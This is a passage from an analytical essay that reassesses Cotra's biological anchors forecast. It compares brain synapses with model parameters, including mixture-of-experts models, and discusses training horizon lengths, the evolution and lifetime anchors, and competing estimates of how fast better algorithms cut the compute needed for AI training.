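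Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* objects more broadly to treating the brain's efficiency as evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build. He regards it as almost no evidence, because evolution tends to produce complex, efficient designs even where a simple, inefficient one would work almost as well. This objection does little to weaken the allowance, because a simple, inefficient design that works could easily need ten times the computation, and Cotra's model already lets developers compensate for inefficiency by buying more computation.

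### The genome's 750 megabytes

The human genome is about 3 billion base pairs long. Each pair has four possible values and so holds two bits, for a total of about 750 million bytes. That is far too little to list the strength of every synapse, so the genome must contain something more like instructions for growing a brain. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* calls this a "genomic bottleneck", in which evolution packs its solutions into a small genome, which then builds circuits that can do complex tasks with little experience.

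Evolution searched among small genomes that produce large brains, which is a much smaller space than all possible large brains. Cotra's genome anchor supposes that AI researchers could do something similar. She centred the parameter count on 7.5e8, allowed about three orders of magnitude on either side, and didn't adjust for the share of the genome that concerns the brain. Astral Codex Ten objects that much of the genome deals with things like the shape of kidney tubules, and that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome 50 times longer than ours.

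The more serious difficulty is how much computation such a network would need for each parameter. It would still run at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, which is some 13 million FLOP per parameter, compared with 30 in Cotra's main estimate. Some programs do combine a lot of computation with few learned numbers. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, for example, evaluated positions using weights tuned on thousands of master games. But its programmers had written the form of that evaluation by hand, and nobody knows how to write the equivalent for a brain.

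Cotra was quite sceptical that researchers could design such a compact network soon, because if it were easy, they would already have done it to save on training. She also proposed a check using mice, whose genome is about as long as ours. If a network needs to be at least a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to pick up a new video game as fast as a person does, training an ordinary network to do this would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so it was no surprise that nobody had. If the cost depended on the length of the mouse genome instead, it would have been between $2 million and $3 million. Researchers had tried this kind of learning by then without much success, and she took that as substantial evidence against the genome count. The evidence is suggestive, but those attempts may have failed because researchers used the wrong method.

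### Models that leave most of their parameters idle

Cotra's conversion assumes that a network uses roughly all of its parameters on every pass. This was true of GPT-3, a "dense" model. But according to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major open-weight language model (one whose parameters anyone can download) released at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 is a mixture of experts. A mixture of experts replaces part of each layer with many smaller networks, the experts, and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them.

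A developer can add experts to a mixture-of-experts model without increasing the computation per token, so the model's total size doesn't determine how much computation it uses. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 256 experts, up from 192 in the previous version. This increase raised the total to 688 billion parameters, while the number active on each token stayed at 33 billion.

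Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a more extreme case. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, with each token going to 16 of 896 experts. At two FLOP per active parameter, and ignoring the extra compute for long texts, a pass takes about 2e11 FLOP. That is 0.07 FLOP per total parameter, well below Cotra's range of 1 to 100. She knew of this exception and mentioned GShard, an early mixture-of-experts model, but didn't account for the exception in her estimate.

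At four passes a second, about human reading speed, a dense language model would need roughly 1e15 parameters to use 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. One with Kimi K3's proportions would need more than 3e16, a hundred times Cotra's median. Because what is normal has changed, "the size a network normally has at the brain's speed" no longer specifies a single number.

Sparse models are arguably more like the brain than dense ones. Kimi K3 uses each parameter, on average, for about one token in 27, or 0.15 times a second at reading speed. That is within Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 spikes per synapse per second. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the fairer comparison is between a sparse model's total parameters and the brain's synapses, and between its active parameters and the brain's FLOP/s.

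### How large are today's models?

The largest open-weight models are still about two orders of magnitude short of 3e14 parameters.

| Model | Weights released | Total parameters | Active per token | Cotra's median ÷ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 300 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 450 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 110 |
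| Qwen3.8-Max | 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 125 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 300 |

The figures for 2025 come from akmaier's *Xiaomi at the Trillion-Parameter Table*, and those for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max come from NVIDIA. The figures for Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, come from Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the weights came out later that month.

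Total parameter count has grown 16-fold since GPT-3, but the number of parameters used for each token has fallen from 175 billion to 104 billion in Kimi K3. Most of this change is recent. Two mixture-of-experts models from March 2024, Grok-1 and DBRX, used about a quarter of their parameters for each token (Tramel 2026, *synthetic pretraining tracker*), while the models in the table use 3% to 6%.

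The gap in computation is much wider than two orders of magnitude. Kimi K3 performs about 8e11 FLOP per subjective second at reading speed. Cotra's figure is about 12,000 times higher for a transformative model and 1,200 times higher for the brain.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the parameter counts of their leading closed models, which could be much larger than open ones. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that in July the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third for overall intelligence, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months. This indirect evidence suggests that if the closed models do have brain-like parameter counts, the extra size improves their performance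 little.

### Is a synapse worth a parameter?

All of this treats one synapse as equivalent to one parameter. *gpt 175bee*, a light-hearted LessWrong post, makes a decent case that the two hold similar amounts of information. A synapse's strength carries about five bits, and developers can compress a parameter to eight bits, or even four, without losing much performance. The post puts the human neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain, at 140 trillion synapses. At five bits each, these would store about 88 terabytes, compared with 2.8 terabytes for Kimi K3 at eight bits per parameter.

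A synapse could hold more information than this suggests. Which two neurons it connects may matter as well as how strongly it connects them, and specifying one neuron out of 100 billion takes 37 bits. That is an upper limit, since most connections are local and many may be more or less random. Processing in dendrites could also mean that reproducing one synapse's contribution takes several parameters. In the extreme case, where each neuron needs its own deep network, the parameter count would be far higher than the synapse count.

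There are also good reasons to think a synapse is worth less than a parameter. One commenter on *gpt 175bee* judged, from what models could already do, that transformers (the design behind current language models) get 10 to 100 times as much out of a parameter as the brain gets out of a synapse, at least after very long training. Another pointed out that networks learn best with far more capacity than the finished skill needs. Engineers can often remove most of a trained network's connections, and young children have many more synapses than adults. By this argument, much of the brain's synapse count is spare capacity for learning.

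Software can also reuse parameters where a brain has to duplicate synapses. An image model can apply the same small set of numbers to every patch of a picture, but the visual cortex needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. *Estimating brain equivalent compute from image recognition* compares the primary visual cortex, with its 280 million neurons, to CoAtNet-7, an image classifier with 2.5 billion parameters. At 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, the primary visual cortex has 100 to 1,000 synapses for each of the classifier's parameters. It occupies about 1% of the brain's volume, so scaling up the classifier by volume would give a whole-brain model of only 250 billion parameters.

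The post acknowledges that the visual cortex does much more than label still pictures, so this estimate is probably too low. Reusing parameters also makes a model smaller without reducing the compute needed to run it. CoAtNet-7 uses each parameter so many times that it performs about 1,000 FLOP per parameter on every image, ten times the top of Cotra's range.

Another way to shrink the count is to leave out whatever an AI system doesn't need. Much of the brain controls muscles, regulates the body or processes smell and touch, and a program that writes software can do without most of this. But the neocortex alone has 1.4e14 synapses, so dropping everything else still leaves a count within the original range of 1e14 to 1e15. Also dropping half the neocortex, to exclude vision and movement, would leave 7e13. To get down to the size of Kimi K3 this way, one would have to argue that 98% of the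 neocortex is irrelevant. Spare capacity and reuse could explain a gap that large much more easily.

### Too high, or not there yet?

Models clearly don't need 3e14 parameters to do useful work, which is an obvious explanation for the gap of two orders of magnitude. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a stated reliability. Mozilla cites a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability for Claude Opus 4.6, and says that an open model will do as well as a closed one on tasks under eight hours.

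But Cotra's estimate of 3e14 parameters was for a single model that could make the world economy grow ten times faster, and no model has done that yet. She didn't claim that useful work needed a brain-sized network, and in 2020 she described two code-completion tools, with 0.37 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, as already a little bit useful. She also allowed for a transformative model being about three orders of magnitude smaller or larger, relative to the brain, than her central guess. A transformative model the size of Kimi K3 would be consistent with her estimate, though towards the low end of her range.

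The other possibility is that today's models still lack something that more parameters would provide. The best candidate is the ability to learn from little experience. Cotra thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, because no training set could cover everything it would meet in a new job or field of research. One commenter on *gpt 175bee* suggested that a small network trained for a long time can match a large one trained briefly. On this view, the brain's many synapses let it learn enough from a single lifetime of experience, while AI developers use fewer parameters and more data, which would produce models that know a great deal but learn slowly.

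The Transmitter offers a competing explanation for why language models learn slowly. It argues that they need many orders of magnitude more data than a toddler because the toddler inherits circuits shaped by evolution. If so, a model with 3e14 parameters and no such inherited circuits would also learn slowly.

Nobody has tried training a network of 3e14 parameters, but that is only weak evidence that it wouldn't help. Even Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, needs data-centre hardware to run, as NVIDIA notes, and a model a hundred times larger would be enormously expensive to train. Developers do care about size. In *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3* (Zhang, 2026), a Moonshot representative compares parameters to the brain's neural connections and says that having more of them can raise the upper limit of what a model can do. Moonshot had an incentive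 to say this, because it was promoting what was then the largest open-weight model in the world. It also credits Kimi K3's performance to a more efficient design, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from size.

A central estimate of 3e14 parameters looks too high. Models with about 1% as many parameters already do hours of skilled work, and there are plausible reasons why one parameter could do the job of many synapses. The case for a lower figure is stronger for knowledge and practised skills than for learning on the job, where the brain's advantage is clearest.

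## How much training would a model of that size need?

By Cotra's estimates, training a roughly brain-sized model would take between 1e31 and 1e38 FLOP. Most of that gap comes from how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Her formula is

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. The last part, K × P^α, is the number of data points. Her central values were 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α.

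For a model that learns new video games as fast as a person, she assumed 3 billion parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. Her formula gives 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 data points, or about 6.5e10. Each data point is an hour of play (3,600 seconds), because it takes about that long to see whether the model learns a game well. Multiplying the number of data points by the seconds in each and the FLOP per second gives 2e25 FLOP. Her text gives 1e11 parameters in this calculation, which would make the answer 17 times larger, but her result matches 3e9.

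For a transformative model with 3e14 parameters, the same formula gives 6.5e14 data points, about two per parameter. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, training takes 6.5e30 FLOP for each second of horizon length.

| Horizon | Middle of the range | Product of central values (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 2e32 | 1e31 |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 2e35 | 3e34 |
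| Long | 1 year | 2e38 | 1e38 |

The products are higher than her medians, by a factor of 20 in the short case. The two columns needn't agree, because she combined whole probability distributions, some of them skewed or correlated. But a gap that large is a reason not to rely much on the first digit of any of these figures.

### How much data per parameter?

Learning theory suggests that the number of data points should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, which would make α equal to 1. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post on how horizon length affects training requirements, cites bounds of this kind. The measurements available in 2020 varied. For language models, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found an exponent of 0.37 for getting the best performance from a fixed amount of compute, and 0.74 for stopping the model from memorising its examples. An earlier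 study of several kinds of task implied 1.39.

Cotra told Filan that she relied mainly on the Kaplan study, with wide error bars. The study covered models of up to a billion parameters, and GPT-3 had since extended the trend to 175 billion. The model whose training compute she was estimating was 1,700 times larger than GPT-3.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the Kaplan result in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion as their compute budget grows, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used about the same compute but had four times as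 many parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

At GPT-3's size, Cotra's formula and the Chinchilla rule roughly agree. The formula gives 1.7 trillion data points and the rule gives 3.5 trillion, though OpenAI used only 300 billion. At 3e14 parameters the gap is wider, because the formula gives 6.5e14 data points and the rule gives 6e15. Using the rule instead of the formula therefore raises the compute requirement about ninefold at that size.

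The Chinchilla rule gives the mix of model size and training data that reaches a given level of performance with the least training compute, but developers can depart from it. A developer who expects heavy use may train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. The rule's figure of 6e15 tokens for a brain-sized model is therefore not the minimum such a model could learn from.

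### How errors in size grow

Because Cotra derived the parameter count from the model's speed, an error in her estimate of the brain's speed changes both the compute per data point and the number of data points. If the data needed grows as model size to the power of 0.8, training compute grows as size to the power of 1.8. Under the Chinchilla rule, it grows as the square of size.

| Error in the brain's FLOP/s | Error in training compute (power 1.8) | Error in training compute (power 2) |
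|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 63 times | 100 times |
| 100 times | 4,000 times | 10,000 times |
| 10,000 times | 16 million times | 100 million times |

The last row uses the width of Carlsmith's range for the mechanistic method, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Four orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the brain become seven or eight in the compute requirement. The same effect would lower the requirement if brain-based estimates of model size are too high. If a transformative model needed only 1% of the size Cotra assumed, the medium-horizon median would fall from 3e34 FLOP to between 3e30 and 8e30.

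Only the three neural network anchors amplify errors like this. The genome anchor fixes the number of parameters separately, so a tenfold error in speed stays tenfold, as it does with the lifetime anchor. Sparse models also weaken the connection between speed and size.

### What counts as a data point?

A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback several times per subjective second. If the model instead has to run a year-long research project, and the only feedback is whether the project succeeded, one data point takes about 30 million subjective seconds. For the same model and number of data points, training then takes about 30 million times as much compute as it would with a one-second horizon.

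Cotra considered any horizon length from one second to several years plausible, and called this input her "biggest source of uncertainty". Her full range extends to 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years. But when Filan asked which input was most important to get right, she ranked the brain's speed first, because it affects every anchor, and horizon length second.

A long horizon is different from noisy feedback. If an image classifier gets feedback on only half its answers, the developer can compensate by processing more images in parallel. A robot learning to make coffee may get a perfectly clear result, but only after it has walked to the kitchen, boiled the water and poured the cup. Cotra told Filan that she was willing to assume future tasks would be about as noisy as current ones, but not to assume the same about horizons, which were already getting longer. Systems that played Atari games in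 2015 took account of roughly the next seven seconds, while those that played StarCraft and Dota in 2020 took account of the next five to ten minutes.

Cotra's main argument for a long horizon is about learning to learn. The standard training method is slow compared with a person. AlphaStar played 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. Cotra doubted that anyone would write a much more efficient method by hand, since decades of use hadn't produced one. She thought developers would have to train a model to develop its own way of learning, as evolution did with animals. To tell which of two such models learns better, developers would have to watch both learn something difficult. In evolution, that comparison took a generation, usually months or years, so she used a similar length as her default horizon.

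She also listed several ways around this. People can reward behaviour that they expect to be useful later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and string them together. Some skills may carry over from short problems to long ones, as the rules of addition do from small numbers to large. The long-term part of a task may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's Dota system had a horizon of about two minutes in a game that lasts about 20 minutes, but it beat strong human players because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

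Astral Codex Ten also argues that if the average employee stays at an AI laboratory for less than a year, then people working in succession on shorter tasks can evidently do valuable research.

Most real training would mix short and long tasks, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. If 1% of the data points last a year, the average is at least 3e5 seconds, or about three and a half days, even if the rest last only a second. Cotra also modelled a gradual decline, in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. These averages differ by a factor of 150,000, and nobody in 2020 had a good way to choose between them.

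### Has short feedback been enough?

Developers still begin by training a language model to predict text, which gives it feedback on every token. They then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a whole task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and earns a reward if the result passes a check. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* proposes estimating the compute for each phase separately. This describes current practice better than a single average horizon does, because the model has already learned most of what it needs from predicting tokens before it starts the longer attempts, which each take more compute.

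These models have become competent at tasks much longer than a single prediction. On METR's measure, GPT-3 had a time horizon of about nine seconds, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

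Cotra's effective horizon length is how long a model waits for feedback in training, while METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can do afterwards, measured by how long they take people. The two are easy to confuse. Astral Codex Ten argues that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because current AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and is approaching tasks that take a day. But the anchor doesn't limit the length of the tasks a model can do once trained. A model that learns mostly from feedback within seconds and then completes a day's work is evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

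Cotra told Filan that she would put a lot more weight on short horizons if training a model to play a certain kind of puzzle game, one that takes a good player an hour and gives no score until the end, took much less compute than a one-hour horizon implied. Kimi K3 allows a rough version of this test. It has 104 billion active parameters and uses about 8e11 FLOP per subjective second, so her formula gives 3e27 FLOP for a one-hour horizon. That would have cost about $8 billion at the price she expected for 2025. It seems very unlikely that Moonshot spent that much on one training run, yet open models now do hours of skilled work.

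Reinforcement learning complicates this, because it does use longer horizons. In a November 2026 article for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman attributes a recent acceleration in AI progress mainly to the long chains of written reasoning that models learn through reinforcement learning, and calls the result "test-time scaling". So these abilities didn't come from feedback on single words alone.

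In reinforcement learning, an attempt that runs to 30,000 tokens and ends in a pass or a fail gives the model one result, where ordinary text of the same length would have given it 30,000. By that crude count, reinforcement learning is thousands of times less efficient, which is the penalty Cotra's formula would predict. Developers could afford to scale it up because they started from almost nothing. Using ten times as much raises the total bill by 9% when reinforcement learning is 1% of a training run, but multiplies the bill by 5.5 when it is half. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, expects progress on long tasks to slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. If it does, horizon length will have mattered after all, but later than the formula suggested.

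METR's tasks also suit AI better than most long projects do. They are mainly self-contained software problems that a program can mark, similar to the tasks that developers can most easily use for reinforcement learning. METR reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when the scoring covers the overall quality of their work. There is also little evidence on the longest tasks. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in its January update, but had timed people on only five of them. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says that most work lasting months requires collaboration, which none of its tasks do.

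The evidence so far favours short or medium horizons for work that someone can specify and check. Cotra thought developers were more likely to get horizons down to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and they seem to be ahead of that schedule. But the evidence does little to test her argument about learning to learn, because a model can finish a 12-hour programming task using what it already knows. Testing that argument would require putting a model in an unfamiliar job and seeing whether it had improved after six months.

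### Evolution and a single lifetime

Two anchors estimate total compute directly from biology, without using parameter counts or horizon lengths. For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation that all nervous systems were doing at a typical moment. Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 1e16 seconds. She based the computation on nematodes, which are tiny worms. About 1e21 of them are alive at once, and she assumed 10,000 FLOP/s for each, or 1e25 FLOP/s in total. The roughly seven billion people alive today add up to slightly less, about 7e24 FLOP/s, and for most of that history there were no people. Multiplying the time by the nematode total gives 1e41 FLOP.

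This is probably more than a developer would need just to repeat evolution's search. Natural populations grow as large as their food supply allows, whether or not that makes the search efficient, and survival is a noisy test of ability. By this accounting, AlphaStar's entire training run used about as much compute as a hundredth of a second of evolution, yet it learned to play StarCraft well.

Cotra left the median at 1e41 anyway. She thought she might have missed some of the computation, such as the chemistry of early animals with hardly any neurons, and called leaving the number alone an easy fudge to make up for that. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* instead starts from the energy available to living things and suggests an upper bound of 1.8e40, less than one order of magnitude lower. A bigger problem is that her estimate counts the animals' nervous systems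 but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. If a worm uses 10,000 FLOP/s, simulating the soil around it could easily take more.

The lifetime anchor starts from a much smaller number. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds, from birth to age 32, performs 1e24 FLOP. In 2022 Google trained the language model PaLM with more than twice that, about 2.5e24 FLOP according to Epoch AI, and the model didn't transform the economy.

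Cotra had already concluded that the raw figure was too low. GPT-3 had been trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text and AlphaStar on more than 10,000 lifetimes of play, yet neither came close to a person's general ability. Babies may also inherit some knowledge from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like. Finally, training a model seemed to her more like making a device than running one. In a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, human-made devices were typically one to three orders of magnitude worse than natural ones in the energy they use, but three to five orders worse in the energy it takes to make them.

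She settled on a factor of 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", which put the median at 1e27 FLOP, and added a long tail of higher values in case that wasn't enough. She then excluded the amounts of compute that developers could already afford, which raised the median to 1e28. About a tenth of the total increase, on a logarithmic scale, would have been enough to exceed PaLM's training compute, so the anchor easily passes that comparison.

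Cotra thought this anchor was most likely to be right if the model was much smaller than the brain, at 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, and learned from feedback within one to ten seconds. For a model at the upper end of that range with 1e12 parameters, her formula gives between 7e24 and 7e25 FLOP of training. She considered the small size quite unlikely, because engineers would have to build something much more efficient than a brain. Kimi K3's FLOP per subjective second is within her range and it did much of its learning from text, so it nearly meets both conditions. It isn't transformative, and a model that is may have to be much larger. But developers now build their models in the way she thought least likely to work, and the 5% weight she gave this anchor looks too low.

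## How fast do better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed?

The compute requirements in the previous section all assume 2020 algorithms, but algorithmic progress, which includes better data, lowers those requirements every year. Cotra assumed they would halve every two to three years, which is a 1.3- to 1.4-fold reduction a year. Later central estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, and Astral Codex Ten says this input is much of the reason her forecast was too late.

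### The measurement behind Cotra's figure

Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown (2020), two researchers at OpenAI. Their paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern interest in neural networks. Their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. They trained later designs, mostly from public code, until each one reached that score, and counted the FLOP. By 2019 the most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and each pass used half the compute.

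A 44-fold gain in seven years means the computation needed halved every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. Seemingly minor choices can change this estimate considerably. AlexNet had nearly reached its final score after 62 of its 90 training passes, and the gain would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped there. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that controls how quickly a model adjusts its parameters, the measured efficiency of the newer designs often rose by a factor of two to four.

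The computation needed for some other tasks had fallen faster, though over shorter periods. *AI and efficiency*, a forum post on the same results, lists a 61-fold reduction in three years for translating English into French and an eightfold reduction in one year for playing Go at a given level.

Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress for general tasks than for ImageNet. According to Epoch AI, one of her reasons was that researchers may improve fastest on whatever they can easily measure. Most later estimates were faster than hers, though her concern was reasonable for a single benchmark. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates that the computation needed for image recognition halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 25 months.

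### Two ways to measure it

The direct method, which Hernandez and Brown used, is to pick a score, find the least compute anyone has used to reach it at each date, and draw a line through the points. This requires few assumptions, but there are seldom many points, and an estimate based on only two can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives a fivefold gain every month, or about 240 million-fold a year.

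The alternative is to assume a formula that links performance to compute and date, then fit it to many systems at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide an example that is easy to follow. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data.

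To find k, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe, since those differ in compute but not in algorithms. k averaged 0.168. They then calculated b for each model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. To get the same improvement from compute alone, ln F would have to rise by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, which means multiplying F by e^1.77, or about six. A year of better algorithms and data therefore improves models about as much as using six times the compute.

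The formula's weak point is k, because only three families of models had enough data to estimate it, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models in each. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models gives a gain of about 4 times a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give about 20. A smaller k means that compute explains less of the improvement, so the formula credits more of it to algorithms. Across the three families, the range is from no progress to 50 times a year.

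### From 3 times a year to 60

The most widely used estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded how well each predicted the next word in standard collections of text. Their formula extends the one behind the Chinchilla rule. In its simplest form, it is

L = A ÷ (N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(h(Y − Y₀)))^β

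where L is the model's prediction error, N its parameter count, D the amount of training text, Y the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. Better algorithms enter as growth in the effective size of the model (at rate g) and of the dataset (at rate h), so a 2023 model behaves like a larger 2012 model trained on more text. After testing about 90 variants on models they had held back, they found that the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The 95% interval ran from roughly 5 to 14 months, but Epoch AI later recalculated it with updated data and got anything from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

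Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, got a much higher figure by applying the direct method to models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took scores from Artificial Analysis's index, an average of ten benchmarks, and drew a separate line for each of a dozen score thresholds. The slopes ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, with a median of 16 and an average of 57 when weighted by how much Scher trusted each line. Comparing two Alibaba models gave a similar result. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the compute.

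One reader objected that the method was unreliable because its results were so scattered, and that the results were driven by two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the reader withdrew the point about those two models. Other objections are harder to answer. Newer models may look better than they are, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and benchmark questions leak into training data over time. Scher's own overall estimate was lower than the headline figure, at a 20-fold reduction a year with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. For the following year, the reader forecast a 13-fold reduction and Scher a 20-fold one.

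Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 and *Rosetta Stone* estimates, reviewed all this work for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho's best guess was that the computation needed falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but Ho warned that this guess might change for trivial reasons. One supporting case is gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad multiple-choice exam, which implies a yearly reduction by a factor of 2 to 5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6.

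These rates look closer together than they are, because the differences compound.

| Estimate | Factor per year | Halving time | Gain over six years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3 to 1.4 | 2 to 3 years | 4 to 8 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | 16 months | 23 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7 | 8.4 months | 380 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 4.6 months | 47,000 |
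| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 3.6 months | 1 million |
| Scher, median | 16 | 2.9 months | 17 million |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 | 2 months | 47 billion |

Ho finds even a millionfold saving in computation hard to believe, because the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, don't differ enough to explain it. Either the measurements are wrong or most of the gain comes from something other than new algorithms.

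### Differences between laboratories

The 2024 formula assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this can't be right, and that the error could be large. Suppose one developer has much better methods than its rivals and can release the best model without using much data. Models trained on little data will then look surprisingly good, so the fitted formula will underestimate how much data helps. As a result, it will overestimate how much of the improvement over the years came from better algorithms.

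There is some evidence that this happened. In experiments that vary the amount of data but keep the algorithm fixed, the exponent β, which measures how much data helps, is about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, so if the experimental value is right, their estimate of that rate is about nine times too high.

The factor of nine divides the exponential growth rate, not the factor of 3, so it makes the halving time nine times as long. If it held for the whole estimate, the halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, which is longer than even Cotra assumed.

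That is the extreme case, and Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass that covers only the data half of the formula. Ho and colleagues explained their low exponent differently, by the scale of the models in their sample. The bias could also make progress look too slow. If the developers with the best algorithms also have the most data, the formula attributes gains from algorithms to data. In Whitfill's simulation, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 93% when better algorithms went with smaller datasets, and as 16.5% when they went with larger ones. Those figures depend on how much Whitfill assumed the laboratories differ, but the bias could go in either direction, so the objection is a better reason to widen the interval than to lower the estimate.

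The *Rosetta Stone* method largely avoids this problem when it estimates k, because it compares models that share a recipe. But that means it has to rely on those three Llama families.

### Gains that grow with scale

Both formulas also assume that a better algorithm reduces the computation needed by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training old and new designs side by side.

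They began with a small modern transformer and replaced its components with older versions. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted that the modern design would need 21.7 times less compute than a design from before the transformer, but it needed only 7.9 times less. Including other researchers' findings on improvements that these experiments didn't test still left the total gain below 100-fold, whereas the rate from Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

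Scale could explain the difference. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of various sizes alongside LSTMs, an older type of network for processing text. In the version of the paper that Epoch AI reviewed, the modern transformer was 6.3 times more efficient than the LSTM at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3e16. Undoing the smaller improvements made since 2017 hardly affected how the transformer scaled, so its growing advantage seems to come from the basic design. Extending the trend to 1e23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Nearly all of that comes from the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction to the balance between parameters and data, whose benefit also grows with scale.

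A revised version makes more modest claims, reporting 7.9-fold and 29-fold gains at two levels of performance and extrapolating only to 1.3e22 FLOP, the scale of 2023. The total gain at that scale is 3,360-fold, or a factor of about 2.1 per year. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

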